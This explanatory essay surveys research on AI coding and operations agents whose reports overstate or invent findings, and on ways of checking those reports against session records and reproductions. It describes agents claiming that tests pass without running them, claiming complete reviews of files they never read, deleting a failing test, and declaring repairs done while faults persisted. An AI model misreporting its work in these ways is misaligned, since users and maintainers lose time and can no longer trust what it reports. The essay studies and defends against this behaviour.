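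The way the researchers found their cases probably makes false problems look rarer than they are. A user who is told that a program works will soon run it and find out whether it does, but one who is told that a healthy component is faulty may replace it, see everything still working and conclude that the agent was right. Most development sessions also involve building something, which gives agents fewer chances to report false findings than an investigation would.

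To measure how common unfaithful claims are, Yang and colleagues took a separate random sample of 435 reports and compared each with the records of the work that preceded it. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%) and two or more in 100. The standard is strict and counts small errors along with serious ones, so a report with an unfaithful claim isn't necessarily worthless.

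In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) looked only for severe cases and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of 8,600 sessions. Many of those sessions came from SWE-chat, the public collection that Yang and colleagues used, so most of the difference probably reflects how severe a case had to be for each study to count it. In one of the severe cases, an agent said it had converted a set of tests after deleting one it couldn't get to work.

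### How little of a session reaches the report

An agent's final report has to leave out most of what the agent did. To measure how much, *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' final messages with the logs of their actions, using the 5,851 sessions and 355,942 tool calls in SWE-chat. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the actions in its session. A language model that tried to reconstruct the types of action from the report alone scored 0.20, where 1 is perfect.

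The 9.4% figure mainly shows that reports are short. The method matches each claim to at most one action, so a sentence about editing twelve files counts as mentioning one edit. A typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims, so even an honest report of typical length could hardly have covered more than about 7% of the actions. The low coverage still matters to anyone checking a diagnosis, because the comparison with a healthy day, or the search that found nothing, is probably among the actions left out.

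Reports omitted only about 1.6 percentage points more of the work in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code than in other sessions, so a short report also did not indicate a problem.

A second, more worrying result is that the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan rather than the work it had done. Agents skipped an average of 27.7% of the steps they had said they would take. An agent that planned to test each component separately but didn't might therefore write as though it had. The measure is too coarse to prove this, because it compares only the order of broad types of action, such as reading and writing, and most reports contain few claims to compare.

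Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to count unsupported claims, but failed. A language model classified 35.3% of claims as unsupported by the log. The researchers then checked 99 of the claims by hand without seeing the model's labels, and their labels matched the model's only 56% of the time. Cohen's kappa was 0.185, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model had classified 67% of these claims as supported, while the researchers classified 36% as supported.

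The researchers published the failed check and drew no conclusions from the 35.3%, which they consider a lower bound because the model was too lenient. The hand-checked share isn't a good estimate for all reports either, since it covers only claims that simple text matching couldn't settle. But the individual examples are clear. One agent reported "All tests pass" in a session where it had searched the test files but never run them. Another said it had created a pull request, but its log showed only commands that inspected an existing test run.

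### Reviews of files that nobody opened

Some findings depend on the agent having found nothing wrong elsewhere. If an agent reports that it checked every service and only the database looked abnormal, the case against the database depends on whether it did check every service. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested whether such statements are true. Its benchmark, OverclaimBench, has five review tasks, including a security audit of a billing service and a check of 240 mathematical proofs. Each set of files was small enough to fit in the prompt of every model tested, and the researchers had planted one to four defects in each set.

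Twelve models completed 1,140 runs. The researchers counted a file as covered if the run's tool output contained at least one line unique to that file. By this generous standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs.

| What the agent did | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Saw part of every file | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Skipped files and admitted it | 13.3% | 76.8% |
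| Skipped files and didn't mention it | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Skipped files and claimed a complete review | 35.9% | 58.2% |

In 80.4% of the incomplete reviews, the agent either claimed to have read everything or didn't mention that it hadn't. The agents that admitted they had skipped material missed the most defects, partly because many of them were working on the proofs, where defects were hard to spot. But their readers knew that the rest still needed review.

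Agents could also misreport files they had read. When the researchers gave a model a single faulty proof to approve, in some runs it restated the faulty step correctly without mentioning the change, then certified the proof. It declared every step justified, although the faulty step was the only one with no justification. The model seems to have described the proof it expected. An agent could likewise describe a familiar fault that isn't in the code.

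The researchers also ran six of the models with instructions either to use subagents or to work alone. Subagents helped the agents read more and raised the share of planted defects they reported from 49.9% to 69.6%. Among the reviews that were still incomplete, however, the misleading share rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. Smyth and colleagues conclude that subagents don't make agents more honest, which is true of the incomplete reviews. But far fewer reviews were incomplete, so the share of all reviews that misled the user fell from 46% to about 31%. A team that wants fewer misleading reviews would still do better with subagents, although Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

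This may happen because training rewards reports that look complete. If the people or programs grading a model can't see which files it opened, a report that mentions a gap may score worse than one that leaves it out. Smyth and colleagues didn't test this explanation. OpenAI has blamed graders of this kind for false claims by its older model o3, and has trained against the problem by rewarding honest admissions of failure. The GPT-5.6 models in OverclaimBench came out later, but 93.6% of their incomplete reviews were still misleading.

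The rates apply to long, tedious reviews. The researchers chose such tasks because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They refined the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models.

### When later work relies on the report

A person reading a doubtful report can ask about it, but an agent that resumes the work in a new session usually has only the notes from the previous one. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent added four files to a list of six pending tasks and reported that the total had gone from 6 to 14. The wrong total also went into a project file called `STATE.md`. The user noticed the jump, and the agent recounted, found ten, and had to correct the file through a pull request. If the user hadn't noticed, the next session would have started with a total of 14.

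A false diagnosis in such a file would do more harm. If an agent reads there that a connection leak is losing orders, it has a hypothesis before it runs its first query. Riddell and colleagues found that fixing on one hypothesis early was among the clearest predictors of a wrong answer. The original tool output may no longer be available to correct the diagnosis.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Gupta, 2026) measures how often agents recover from mistakes in earlier work. Ten agents completed 95% of coding requests given one at a time, but only 51% when the requests came in chains of 20, each building on the last. The agents declared a request done once their own tests passed, even if those tests had missed a mistake. After a missed mistake, the next request failed about twice as often, and the agents rarely found the original mistake later. When asked whether a piece of code was correct,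 they were right 53% of the time, little better than guessing.

These mistakes were in code, where a test can catch them, unlike a false finding written in a progress file. Telling the agent "that's wrong" after a failed request and giving it one chance to repair the code raised completion only from 51% to 59%, but repaired mistakes did no further harm to later requests.

### The time it takes to correct a report

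Yang and colleagues found that after a user challenged a claim, correcting the problem took an average of 4.29 more messages from the user and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were lower, at three messages and 5.57 minutes, because a few cases took very long. In the slowest tenth, the agent worked for more than 32 minutes.

Developers lose more time than these totals show, because the researchers left out the time between the agent's reply and the user's next message, when the user reads the answer, tries the program and works out what to ask. They also counted only problems that somebody noticed. However, the totals include time spent finishing or repairing the work itself, which would have been needed even if the agent had reported honestly. A language model, whose labels the researchers reviewed, classed 40.28% of these users' messages as dissatisfied, compared with 17.90%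 of messages from other sessions.

Developers who dispute a finding from their own agent at least know the project and can see the session, whereas volunteers who maintain open-source software receive findings from strangers' agents without the session records.

### What false reports cost the curl project

At curl, the data-transfer project that stopped paying for security reports, seven experienced maintainers assessed every report of a suspected vulnerability, as lead developer Daniel Stenberg explained in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025). Each assessment took from hours to several days and usually involved several maintainers. Most reports turned out not to describe a security problem.

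In the slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg examines one invented report. It named a nonexistent function as the cause and included a made-up session with a debugger, a tool for inspecting a running program. The crash described in the session didn't happen, and even the values shown in the processor's memory were invented. A maintainer still had to look for the function and try to trigger the crash before dismissing the report.

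LWN, a Linux news site, reported Stenberg's estimate that one in six security reports to curl used to describe a real flaw, but that only one in 20 or 30 now did. Stenberg suspected that people were submitting reports for the money, since curl paid between $500 and $10,000 for a confirmed flaw. The project ended the payments at the end of January 2026.

*curl Removes Bug Bounties*, a blog post that quotes Swedish press coverage of the decision, notes that Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections. In October 2026, Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* that invented reports had been "practically gone" since the spring. He said that all of the hundreds of reports from the previous few months had involved AI, and that they were typically accurate, though far too long. He praised the working demonstrations that often came with them, which people once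 found hard to produce.

Even accurate reports overload curl's maintainers, because there are so many of them. The project took no vulnerability reports in July 2026 to give its overworked security team a rest, according to *curl возобновляет приём отчётов об уязвимостях после месячного перерыва* (2026), a news item on the Russian site Linux.org.ru. By late October, about ten new reports were arriving each day, and Stenberg wrote in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026* that he had spent most of a week sorting them. Since 26 October, the project has asked people to submit less serious vulnerabilities in public, so that more volunteers can help assess them. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg described the key maintainers as strained and overloaded.

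Agents still misjudge how serious a problem is. When Anthropic's Mythos model examined curl in the spring, its report listed five "Confirmed security vulnerabilities", though nobody outside the model had confirmed them. According to *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), the security team spent hours on the five and confirmed one. Of the other four, three were false positives and one was an ordinary bug.

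A larger batch followed in November from OSS-Scanner, a service in which Anthropic scans open-source projects that have asked for it. Its email announced 45 security vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' initial verdicts:

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Of the 45 reports, 41 identified a real problem in the code, but only five identified a vulnerability. Whether this is a good result depends on which counts as a finding. Reporting the 36 ordinary bugs as vulnerabilities resembles over-diagnosis, because the agent described a real condition but exaggerated its importance. Stenberg considers the reports high quality but thinks they use the word "vulnerability" much too readily. He also points out that curl had recently raised its threshold for minor vulnerabilities,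 so some of the 36 might have qualified a year earlier, and that human reporters misjudge severity too.

The exaggeration creates extra work even when the bug is real. Each confirmed vulnerability needs a public advisory, and companies that use curl then have to act on it. Many of the recent reports describe combinations of settings that no real program is likely to use. Some of the 45 came with a patch that was almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to work through a long report and write the fix.

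The recommended fix in the finding that was completely wrong would have replaced curl's correct code with a version that introduced the vulnerability it was meant to prevent.

Another 25 findings from the same scanner arrived in the first week of December, all low severity. The team was preparing a release and already had 19 vulnerabilities to announce with it, as Stenberg wrote in *[Daniel's week] December 5, 2026*, so it put off looking at the new ones until after the release.

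## Checking each claim against the recorded output

Unlike curl's maintainers, a developer whose own agent reports a fault can usually check the report against the session record. This is one form of *grounding check*, a test of whether recorded output or the system's behaviour supports a claim. It can expose a false finding before anyone changes the system.

### The procedure

Suppose the agent in the checkout example writes: "A connection leak is losing orders. The service logged 40 resets in ten minutes, open connections rose from 20 to 200, and 12 orders never shipped." A reviewer can check this in five steps:

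1. Split the report into claims that could be true or false separately.
2. For each claim, find the command or query it rests on and the output that came back.
3. Confirm that the output contains the number or text in the claim.
4. Confirm that the output concerns the same object, time, version and scope as the claim.
5. Mark every claim that fails a step as unsupported.

| Claim | What the record contains | Result |
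|---|---|---|
| The service logged 40 resets in ten minutes | A log search that returned 40 resets | Supported |
| Open connections rose from 20 to 200 | No command that returned a connection count | Unsupported |
| 12 orders never shipped | A query that found 12 orders with no shipping time | Supports only "had no shipping time when the query ran" |
| The service has a connection leak | No measurement of a leak | Unsupported |
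| The leak is losing orders | The 12 orders, still in the table, and nothing linking them to the resets | Unsupported |

An unsupported claim may still be true, so the reviewer next asks the agent which command returned the connection count. If no command did, the agent invented the number.

A quote can match the recorded output and still not support the claim, because the output may describe something other than what the claim is about. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that pushed a fix and reported that production was "deployed and healthy". A health check had passed, but its result showed an older commit, and the new version hadn't started. Another agent wrote that a fix was "already on that PR", though the pull request had merged more than an hour before the fix existed. Both agents falsely claimed success, but the same mistake produces a false fault if an agent reads an error from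 the old version and reports that the new one is broken.

Scope matters most when the agent claims that something is absent. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* introduces Sauron, a program that checks other agents' work. To confirm that an agent never called a certain tool, Sauron checks every recorded call. It doesn't treat an empty search result or a truncated view of a file as evidence about unexamined material.

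The reviewer also has to read the query, because the output of the faulty join described earlier gives no sign of the double counting.

### What a plain program can do

An ordinary program can find the command and confirm the quoted text if the software running the agent keeps a full record. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes software that issues a signed receipt for every tool call, recording which tool ran, how many results it returned and some key facts from the output. The model doesn't have the signing key, so it can't forge a receipt for a call that never happened.

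Basu tested the system on 1,800 constructed agent responses, 1,200 of which contained a planted error. It caught 94.2% of references to invented tool calls, 91.3% of false claims that a search had found nothing, and 87.6% of wrong counts. It raised a false alarm on 4% of the clean responses and took less than 15 milliseconds per response. Planted errors are probably easier to catch than real ones. Receipts also can't show that a tool returned wrong data or that the agent reasoned badly from correct data.

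The system also caught 82.3% of inferences that the agent had presented as direct observations, but it relied partly on the model to label its own inferences. Splitting prose into claims and deciding what an output means both take judgement, from a person or a model. Checking the time or version also takes judgement, unless the claim and the output both include a timestamp or commit identifier, in which case the check can be mechanical.

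Sauron divides the work in a similar way. Each claim comes with a pointer to its source, and Sauron rejects the claim if it can't retrieve that source. A program checks exact claims, such as a stored value or the order of two events, against the source. Claims that need interpretation go to a separate model call, which receives only the claim and the cited text, so the investigator's reasoning can't influence it.

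Sauron detected 97% of the faults planted in recorded runs of a personal assistant and flagged 2% of the clean runs. Two other checkers received the complete record as text and detected 84% and 74%, with more false alarms. A checker therefore needs a method for using the record as well as access to it. In a separate test, removing the model check lowered Sauron's accuracy slightly, while also giving the model the exact claims made no difference. Plain comparisons still resist text planted in a log, which can mislead a model but can't change whether two numbers match.

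Removing the record of the agent's actions did far more harm than removing either check. Checking claims this way requires keeping the raw output, which is another reason for agents to pass it to each other along with their summaries.

### FaithDetector

Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector to check agents' work reports. It uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and receives the complete report and the relevant record of the work done before the report, but nothing from afterwards. It picks out the checkable claims, compares them with the record, and labels each as faithful or unfaithful, with the evidence and a reason. Its instructions are based on the patterns of unfaithful reporting that the researchers had found earlier.

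For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same material and asked, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" They tested both methods on 2,356 claims from 409 real reports. The figure of 484 unfaithful claims and the other counts in this table are calculated from the published percentages.

| | FaithDetector | Plain request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught | 421 | 289 |
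| Unfaithful claims missed | 63 | 195 |
| Faithful claims wrongly flagged | 42 | 78 |
| Precision on unfaithful claims | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Recall on unfaithful claims | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

Precision is the share of flagged claims that really were unfaithful, and recall is the share of unfaithful claims that the method flagged. The F1 score combines them and is high only if both are high:

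F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

*Macro-F1* is the average of two F1 scores, one for finding unfaithful claims and one for recognising faithful ones. FaithDetector scored 88.91% and 97.21%, which average 93.06%. The two scores count equally even though faithful claims are about four times as common. A method that labelled every claim faithful would be right 79% of the time, but its macro-F1 would be about 44%.

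The plain request missed two-fifths of the unfaithful claims, so asking a strong model whether a report is accurate is a weak check. The study doesn't establish why FaithDetector did better, because FaithDetector had a list of error patterns and an instruction to judge individual claims, and the plain request had neither.

The results may also somewhat overstate FaithDetector's performance. The researchers left out claims they couldn't settle from the records, which a reviewer would still have to deal with, and they warn that their own labels may contain some of the same errors as the detector's output. The scores also combine all kinds of claims, so they don't show how well FaithDetector catches false findings in particular.

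Some of FaithDetector's false alarms came from requiring too much evidence. One agent reported that `npm install`, which downloads the packages a project needs, had created a file called `package-lock.json`. The record showed that the file hadn't existed before and that the command had succeeded in the same folder. The command normally creates this file, so the researchers accepted the claim. FaithDetector rejected it because the agent hadn't looked for the file afterwards.

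A reviewer who applies that standard everywhere will reject many sound inferences. Matching the standard to the consequences makes more sense. Before deleting a table or restarting production, the agent should confirm even a likely side effect, which can be as quick as listing a folder.

### Keeping rival explanations on the record

Every observation in a diagnosis can be correct and still fit more than one cause. Bi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *JustDiag!*, describe a system from June 2026 that records competing explanations along with the evidence for and against each. It starts with two to four hypotheses and breaks each into claims that the telemetry could support or contradict. Specialist agents, for example for networks or storage, then assess each claim as supported, contradicted or lacking enough evidence. The system ranks the hypotheses by a score:

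score of a hypothesis = total support for its claims − total contradiction of its claims

Each assessment adds the agent's confidence, from 0 to 1, multiplied by 1.5, 1 or 0.75 depending on the claim's priority. The system can close a case as resolved or provisionally resolved, request more evidence, or mark the investigation as stalled. For a stalled case, it still lists the leading explanation, the remaining alternatives, the conflicts and the next check to make.

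The researchers tested JustDiag with Gemini 3 Flash on 66 real incidents from a large data centre. GPT-5.4 graded the diagnoses, using accounts by the site's engineers as a reference. The average score was 57.7 with the structured record and 51.0 without it. This gain is modest, given that scores varied between incidents with a standard deviation of about 20 points. JustDiag also took about 45% longer and used about 41% more tokens. A second grade, for the quality of the recorded reasoning, rose from 44.0 to 50.5, but this grade partly rewards the system for producing the kind of record it measures.

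In a small test on ten incidents, removing the links to evidence lowered the reasoning grade from 53.8 to 35.4, but the diagnosis grade only from 53.6 to 49.1. The agents could still write a plausible diagnosis, but a reviewer had much less to check it against.

In one incident, a surge of connections overwhelmed a machine, which in turn caused storage problems. The version without the record identified the disk as the cause and closed the case. JustDiag rated the surge the more likely cause, in line with the engineers' account, but marked the case as stalled because it hadn't ruled out the closest alternative, which an engineer could test next.

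JustDiag did worse on a second incident, which it marked as resolved with no conflicts on record. It attributed the incident to heavy disk writing, while the engineers attributed it to a burst of incoming traffic that exhausted the machine's resources. JustDiag's record compared the disk, the processor and memory swapping as possible causes, but left out the traffic. Bi and colleagues present this as an example of clean closure, and they caution that the engineers' accounts may not be correct.

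The scoring can also make evidence look stronger than it is. In the same incident, one claim about the disk scored 7.43 in an investigation that lasted two turns. A single assessment can add at most 1.5, so at least five assessments must have supported the claim. All of them came from the same model, so they weren't independent.

### A second model as reviewer

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested whether a different model catches errors that a model misses in its own work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 samples, which included code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and five errors were planted in each. In the main comparison, a fresh session of Claude Opus 4.6 found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. Both models found 35 of the same errors, so together they found 85, or 56.7%. Two reviews by Claude Opus 4.6 found 42.7%.

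The two models therefore overlooked partly different errors, but both missed 65 of the 150. The mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so some of the gain may come from using a better reviewer. An automated matcher decided which errors each review had found, and Song didn't check its accuracy by hand.

A reviewer model from another company can also introduce false findings, so its objections need the same check as the original finding. Song counted 1,995 findings by outside models that matched no planted error, and used a keyword search to attribute 187 of them to the reviewer's own assumptions. In 136 of those, the reviewer said that a feature or tool didn't exist, possibly because it was missing from the reviewer's training data.

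Other tests also give mixed results. *Viva La Vida* (2026) reports on a system that searched for mathematical proofs. In three of 12 cases, a Gemini model approved a supposed solution to an open problem but a GPT model rejected it, which prevented a false announcement. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) had a program confirm every quotation before a model judged what the quotation established. Between 77% and 81% of the verdicts were correct, and using a larger judge or one from another model family did not make them more reliable. The study used small open models, so a stronger judge might have done better.

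Changing the evidence a reviewer sees can help more than changing the reviewer. In *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested pairs of checks on actions that agents proposed, such as altering a database. An action went ahead only if both checks approved it. Many of the actions were unsafe because they were based on out-of-date data.

| Second check | Unsafe actions approved |
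|---|---|
| Same model, same source | 74.2% |
| Different model, same source | 62.9% |
| Same model, independent source | 33.3% |
| Different model, independent source | 22.9% |

If an agent reports missing payments because it queried a replica that is behind the main database, a second model reading the same output will probably agree. A query to the main database would show the payments. The models in this experiment were small. An independent source gave no advantage on a set of financial questions that they handled badly, so the reviewer must also be able to understand the evidence.

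Agreement between models does not confirm a claim. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), models acted as judges and predicted the results of A/B tests. Two judges that differed in model or prompt agreed with each other three to four times more strongly than either agreed with the real results.

### True observations of harmless conditions

Comparing claims with the recorded output catches invented observations and many misread ones, but a true observation of something harmless will still pass. For example, SADE's well-supported reports on healthy networks would pass this check.

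A second model doesn't solve this by itself. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a reviewer from another model family shares fewer errors with the model that wrote the code, but still needs an outside reference for what the code is meant to do. To check a diagnosis, the reviewer needs a reference for what is normal for the system.

The reviewer can address part of this problem by writing down the agent's unstated assumptions and checking those too. If the agent reports 40 resets as a fault, it is assuming that 40 is more than usual, and that claim needs a source like any other. This doesn't always work. If nobody wrote down the reason for a firewall rule, for example, the reviewer will have to ask the people who run the network.

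## Reproducing a problem before reporting it

A claim can match the session record even if the problem has gone away or never existed. To find out whether the problem is real, someone has to make it happen again in the system, which engineers call *reproducing* it.

### What counts as a reproduction

A reproduction is a set of steps that lets someone who hasn't read the agent's explanation see the problem. It can be a failing test, an input that crashes the program, or a measurement that keeps giving the same abnormal value.

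Suppose an agent reviewing the shop's code reports that the shop charges a customer twice if the network loses the first reply. The agent can write a test that simulates the lost reply:

```python
def test_retry_charges_once():
    shop = Shop(network=LosesFirstReply())
    shop.checkout(order_id=5, amount=100)
    assert shop.total_charged(order_id=5) == 100
```

If the agent is right, the test fails because the total is 200. But it would also fail if `Shop` needed a setting that the agent had left out, so the reviewer should check that the failure message shows the 200. Once someone has fixed the code, the same test should pass.

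*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) applies this two-way check to a whole benchmark. In its 20 tasks, agents have to repair faults in live applications. For every task, a scripted correct repair has to pass the grading and an agent that does nothing has to fail it. If the grading gave the same result in both cases, it wouldn't be measuring the fault.

A team can also require a failing test before the agent edits anything, which guards against models damaging correct code when they try to "repair" it. If the agent can't produce a failing test, it has no grounds for an edit. The instruction should say that doing nothing is acceptable, because Gloaguen and colleagues found that telling agents to reproduce a bug helped little without that permission.

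A failing test can still lead to a false finding, because the expected value is the agent's idea of what the program should do. If the agent assumes that customers can't combine two discounts, but the shop allows it, the test will fail on correct code. The expected value needs a source, such as the documentation or the person who runs the shop. Crashes are easier to judge because programs are rarely supposed to crash.

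Anthropic built an agent that writes *property-based tests*. Such a test states a general rule, and software then generates many inputs to look for one that breaks it. The agent found hundreds of potential bugs in popular Python packages such as NumPy and Pandas. The researchers reviewed each one carefully to avoid burdening the packages' maintainers with false reports.

Confirming that a bug can occur also takes more computation. *Finding Bugs using LLMs*, from the database company Materialize, compares two versions of Claude in evaluations that its author calls limited. Opus 4.7 found no more bugs than Opus 4.6, but it raised fewer false alarms because it read more of the surrounding code to check that each bug could be triggered from end to end. This extra checking used far more tokens.

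### A healthy baseline and a result that would disprove the finding

Repeating a measurement doesn't show whether the value is normal. An agent that recounts the 40 connection resets in the checkout log will get 40 again, so it also needs a count from a time when nothing was wrong.

Fu and colleagues recorded such a baseline for each of their three applications before they tested any agent. They ran each application without a fault and measured response times under heavy and light load, error rates, and the share of successful requests. They based the limits for a successful repair on these measurements, so nobody could adjust the limits to suit the results.

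A team with a running system can use its own history as a baseline. The comparison should cover the same hours and days of the week and use rates instead of raw counts. One earlier day isn't enough, because that day may have had an unnoticed fault. Data analysts can get a similar baseline by repeating the analysis on shuffled data.

Before making the comparison, the agent should write down what result would disprove its finding. For example, it could commit to withdrawing the claim of a leak if the number of open connections stays level for an hour under normal traffic. Otherwise, it can explain away almost any result, for instance by deciding after a level hour that the leak must be intermittent. The test also has to distinguish the finding from other explanations. Predicting more resets in the next hour is useless as a test for a leak, because an unreliable network would produce more resets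 too.

Some events, such as a server crash last night, can't be rerun, and the system may delete the logs within a week. The agent should first save the records, then use its diagnosis to predict what records it hasn't read yet will show. If it blames a memory leak in the latest release, memory use should also creep up on other servers with that release, but not on servers with the previous one. A failed prediction is strong evidence against the diagnosis. A successful prediction is weaker evidence than an experiment would be, because the two groups of servers may differ in other ways. Running the release on a test server can show that it leaks memory, but not that the leak caused last night's crash.

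### When a single check succeeds by luck

A correct test result can mislead if the system changes right after the test. Fu and colleagues showed this by modifying a task so that a process outside the agent's reach broke the database again about once a second, and no repair could last. They ran one agent on this version 17 times. In 11 runs, it reported that it had resolved the fault, each time after a test write to the database succeeded in the brief gap before the fault returned. In the other six, it correctly reported that the fault remained. On the unmodified task, it repaired the database and truthfully reported doing so in all 17 runs.

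The 11 reports were false claims of success, but bad timing can produce false reports of faults in the same way. A write that fails during a two-second restart looks just like one that fails because the database is broken.

Repeating the check reduces the risk. If a database works for a share *q* of the time, then:

chance that *n* checks at random moments all succeed = q^n

For a database that works half the time, one check gives the wrong impression in 50% of cases and five checks do so in about 3%. This assumes that the checks are independent, so five writes in the same tenth of a second are hardly better than one. The agent has to spread them over a period longer than any cycle that might affect the system. Incident-Arena's grading measures each application for three minutes under continuing traffic. It also restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again to see whether the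 repair holds.

The main experiment covered 3,000 runs with ten models. In 756 of the failed runs, the agent declared its work complete while the service was still outside its healthy limits. In some of these runs, the repair was correct but a backlog was still clearing. More often, the agent hadn't cleaned up damage left by the fault, such as duplicated records.

More checking alone doesn't solve this. Among runs where the agent had completed the full repair, those with nine or more read-only checks afterwards passed 52% of the time, compared with 63% for those with fewer than five. Harder incidents may prompt more checks, which would explain some of the difference. But agents also undid their own repairs, for example by correcting a setting and then raising it past its safe limit. An agent that keeps checking a system should not change it during those checks.

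### Proving that a warning is false

Code reviewers face the opposite task when they receive a program's list of possible bugs and must decide which to ignore. A *static analyser* looks for bugs by examining code without running it. It produces many false alarms because its analysis includes sequences of events that can never happen.

In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 433 such warnings about advertising software at the Chinese technology company Tencent, whose reviewers had judged 328 of them false. Developers told them that one warning takes 10 to 20 minutes to inspect. At that rate, inspecting the false ones once would take 55 to 109 hours, and Tencent has a second person review every warning that the first dismisses.

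The most effective filter combined static analysis with a language model. The analysis identified the conditions the program must meet to reach the suspected error, and the model judged whether it could meet them all. This removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms, depending on the model, and kept most of the real bugs. Across all the methods that used a language model, checking a warning took 2 to 110 seconds and cost at most 12 cents. Most of these methods did best on divisions by zero and worst on null pointer errors, where a program tries to use an object that isn't there.

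The study treated the reviewers' judgments as the right answers, so if both reviewers missed a real bug, it counted as a false alarm, and a filter that discarded it was credited with a correct decision. Tencent's reviewers are careful, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug that both a model and a human reviewer had missed.

The bug is in an Android audio driver. The driver rejects any number above 16, then copies the 64-bit number into a 32-bit variable, which drops the upper half. It uses the result as the limit of a loop that writes to a list with 16 places. An attacker can supply −(2³² − 17), which passes the check because it is below 16. After the copy it becomes 17, and the loop writes past the end of the list. A reader who sees the check directly above the loop will wrongly conclude that the loop is safe.

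One harmful input is enough to confirm a bug like this. To dismiss the warning, a reviewer has to show that no input at all can cause the error, and a plausible explanation from a model can't establish that. Li and colleagues therefore built EVIDENT, in which the model prepares the evidence and a formal analyser makes the decision:

1. EVIDENT takes the original warning, which states where the untrusted data enters, how it travels, and which line could go wrong.
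2. The model writes a small C program, called a *harness*, that sets up just enough of the driver to examine that line.
3. EVIDENT checks the harness for common mistakes and returns it to the model for correction if it finds any.
4. Frama-C/Eva, an analyser that tracks every value a variable could hold, examines the harness.
5. EVIDENT discards the warning only if the harness passed its checks and Eva has ruled out the error.

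The third step is necessary because the model can accidentally hide a bug. For the audio driver, it might write a harness that limits the input to between 0 and 16, its range in normal use. Eva would then correctly find no error in the harness, but the bug would remain in the driver. EVIDENT therefore requires the harness to allow every value that the variable's type can hold.

Li and colleagues tested EVIDENT on 200 real warnings about Android drivers, 40 of them confirmed bugs. With GPT-5.5, it removed 102 of the 160 false alarms and kept all 40 bugs. With the weakest of the four models tested, it removed 78 false alarms and also kept every bug. When GPT-5.5 made the final decision itself, it removed more false alarms but also discarded 11 to 18 of the bugs, depending on the method. Those methods still scored 2.0 to 5.5 percentage points higher on overall accuracy, because accuracy gives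 equal weight to a lost bug and a leftover false alarm, though most security teams would consider the lost bug worse.

The other 58 false alarms stayed because EVIDENT keeps any warning that it can't rule out. Sometimes the model fails to write a harness that passes the checks, or Eva, the analyser, returns no usable result. In other cases Eva finishes but can't exclude the error. Eva overestimates the values that a variable might take so that it never misses one, and some of those values may be impossible in the real driver. The harness can also leave out relevant code. If an earlier part of the driver limits a number to 10 and the harness starts after that part, Eva has to allow for any value.

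A developer who uses EVIDENT with GPT-5.5 has 98 warnings to read instead of 200, and 41% of them are real instead of 20%. EVIDENT kept all 40 real bugs in this test, but it could still lose some in other code. The checks on the harness look for known kinds of mistake and don't prove that it preserves every route to the bug. With only 40 bugs in the sample, the true loss rate could also be as high as about 7%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

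### Bugs that no automatic test recognises

EVIDENT deals with memory and arithmetic errors, which have an exact definition. A *logic bug* is harder to define. The program runs normally but breaks a rule it is supposed to follow, as when a database returns the wrong rows.

The usual tool for finding bugs automatically is a *fuzzer*, which runs a program on huge numbers of inputs and checks for crashes or memory errors. A crash serves as an *oracle*, an automatic test of whether the program has gone wrong, and it works for almost any program. Logic bugs have no comparable oracle, because correct behavior depends on what the program is for, and often nobody has written it down.

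Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using a language model to find logic bugs. The researchers used 21 bugs that developers had already fixed in the SQLite database and three programs for compressing data or reading images. The model received the code from before the fix and had to supply inputs that would trigger the bug (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*). It succeeded if any input produced different results in the old and fixed versions. The fixed version thus served as the oracle, which is possible only for bugs that someone has already found.

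In *agentic code review*, the model reads the code and looks for broken rules. In an *informal proof*, it tries to show step by step that the code always obeys its rules, and a step it can't justify points to a possible bug. The third method adds model-written checks to a fuzzer. The fourth uses *symbolic execution*, which treats the inputs as unknowns and works out which values would send the program down each path. The researchers ran each method three times per bug with Claude Mythos 5. In one set of runs they gave the model only the code, and in the other they also told it which rule the code broke.

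| Method | Bugs found from the code alone | Bugs found when told the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal proof | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 | 13 |
| Fuzzing | 0 | 1 |

The two simplest methods, which need no special tools, did best. The count of 13 bugs for symbolic execution overstates how well that method worked, because the model found those bugs by reading the code and the symbolic execution engine confirmed only two of them.

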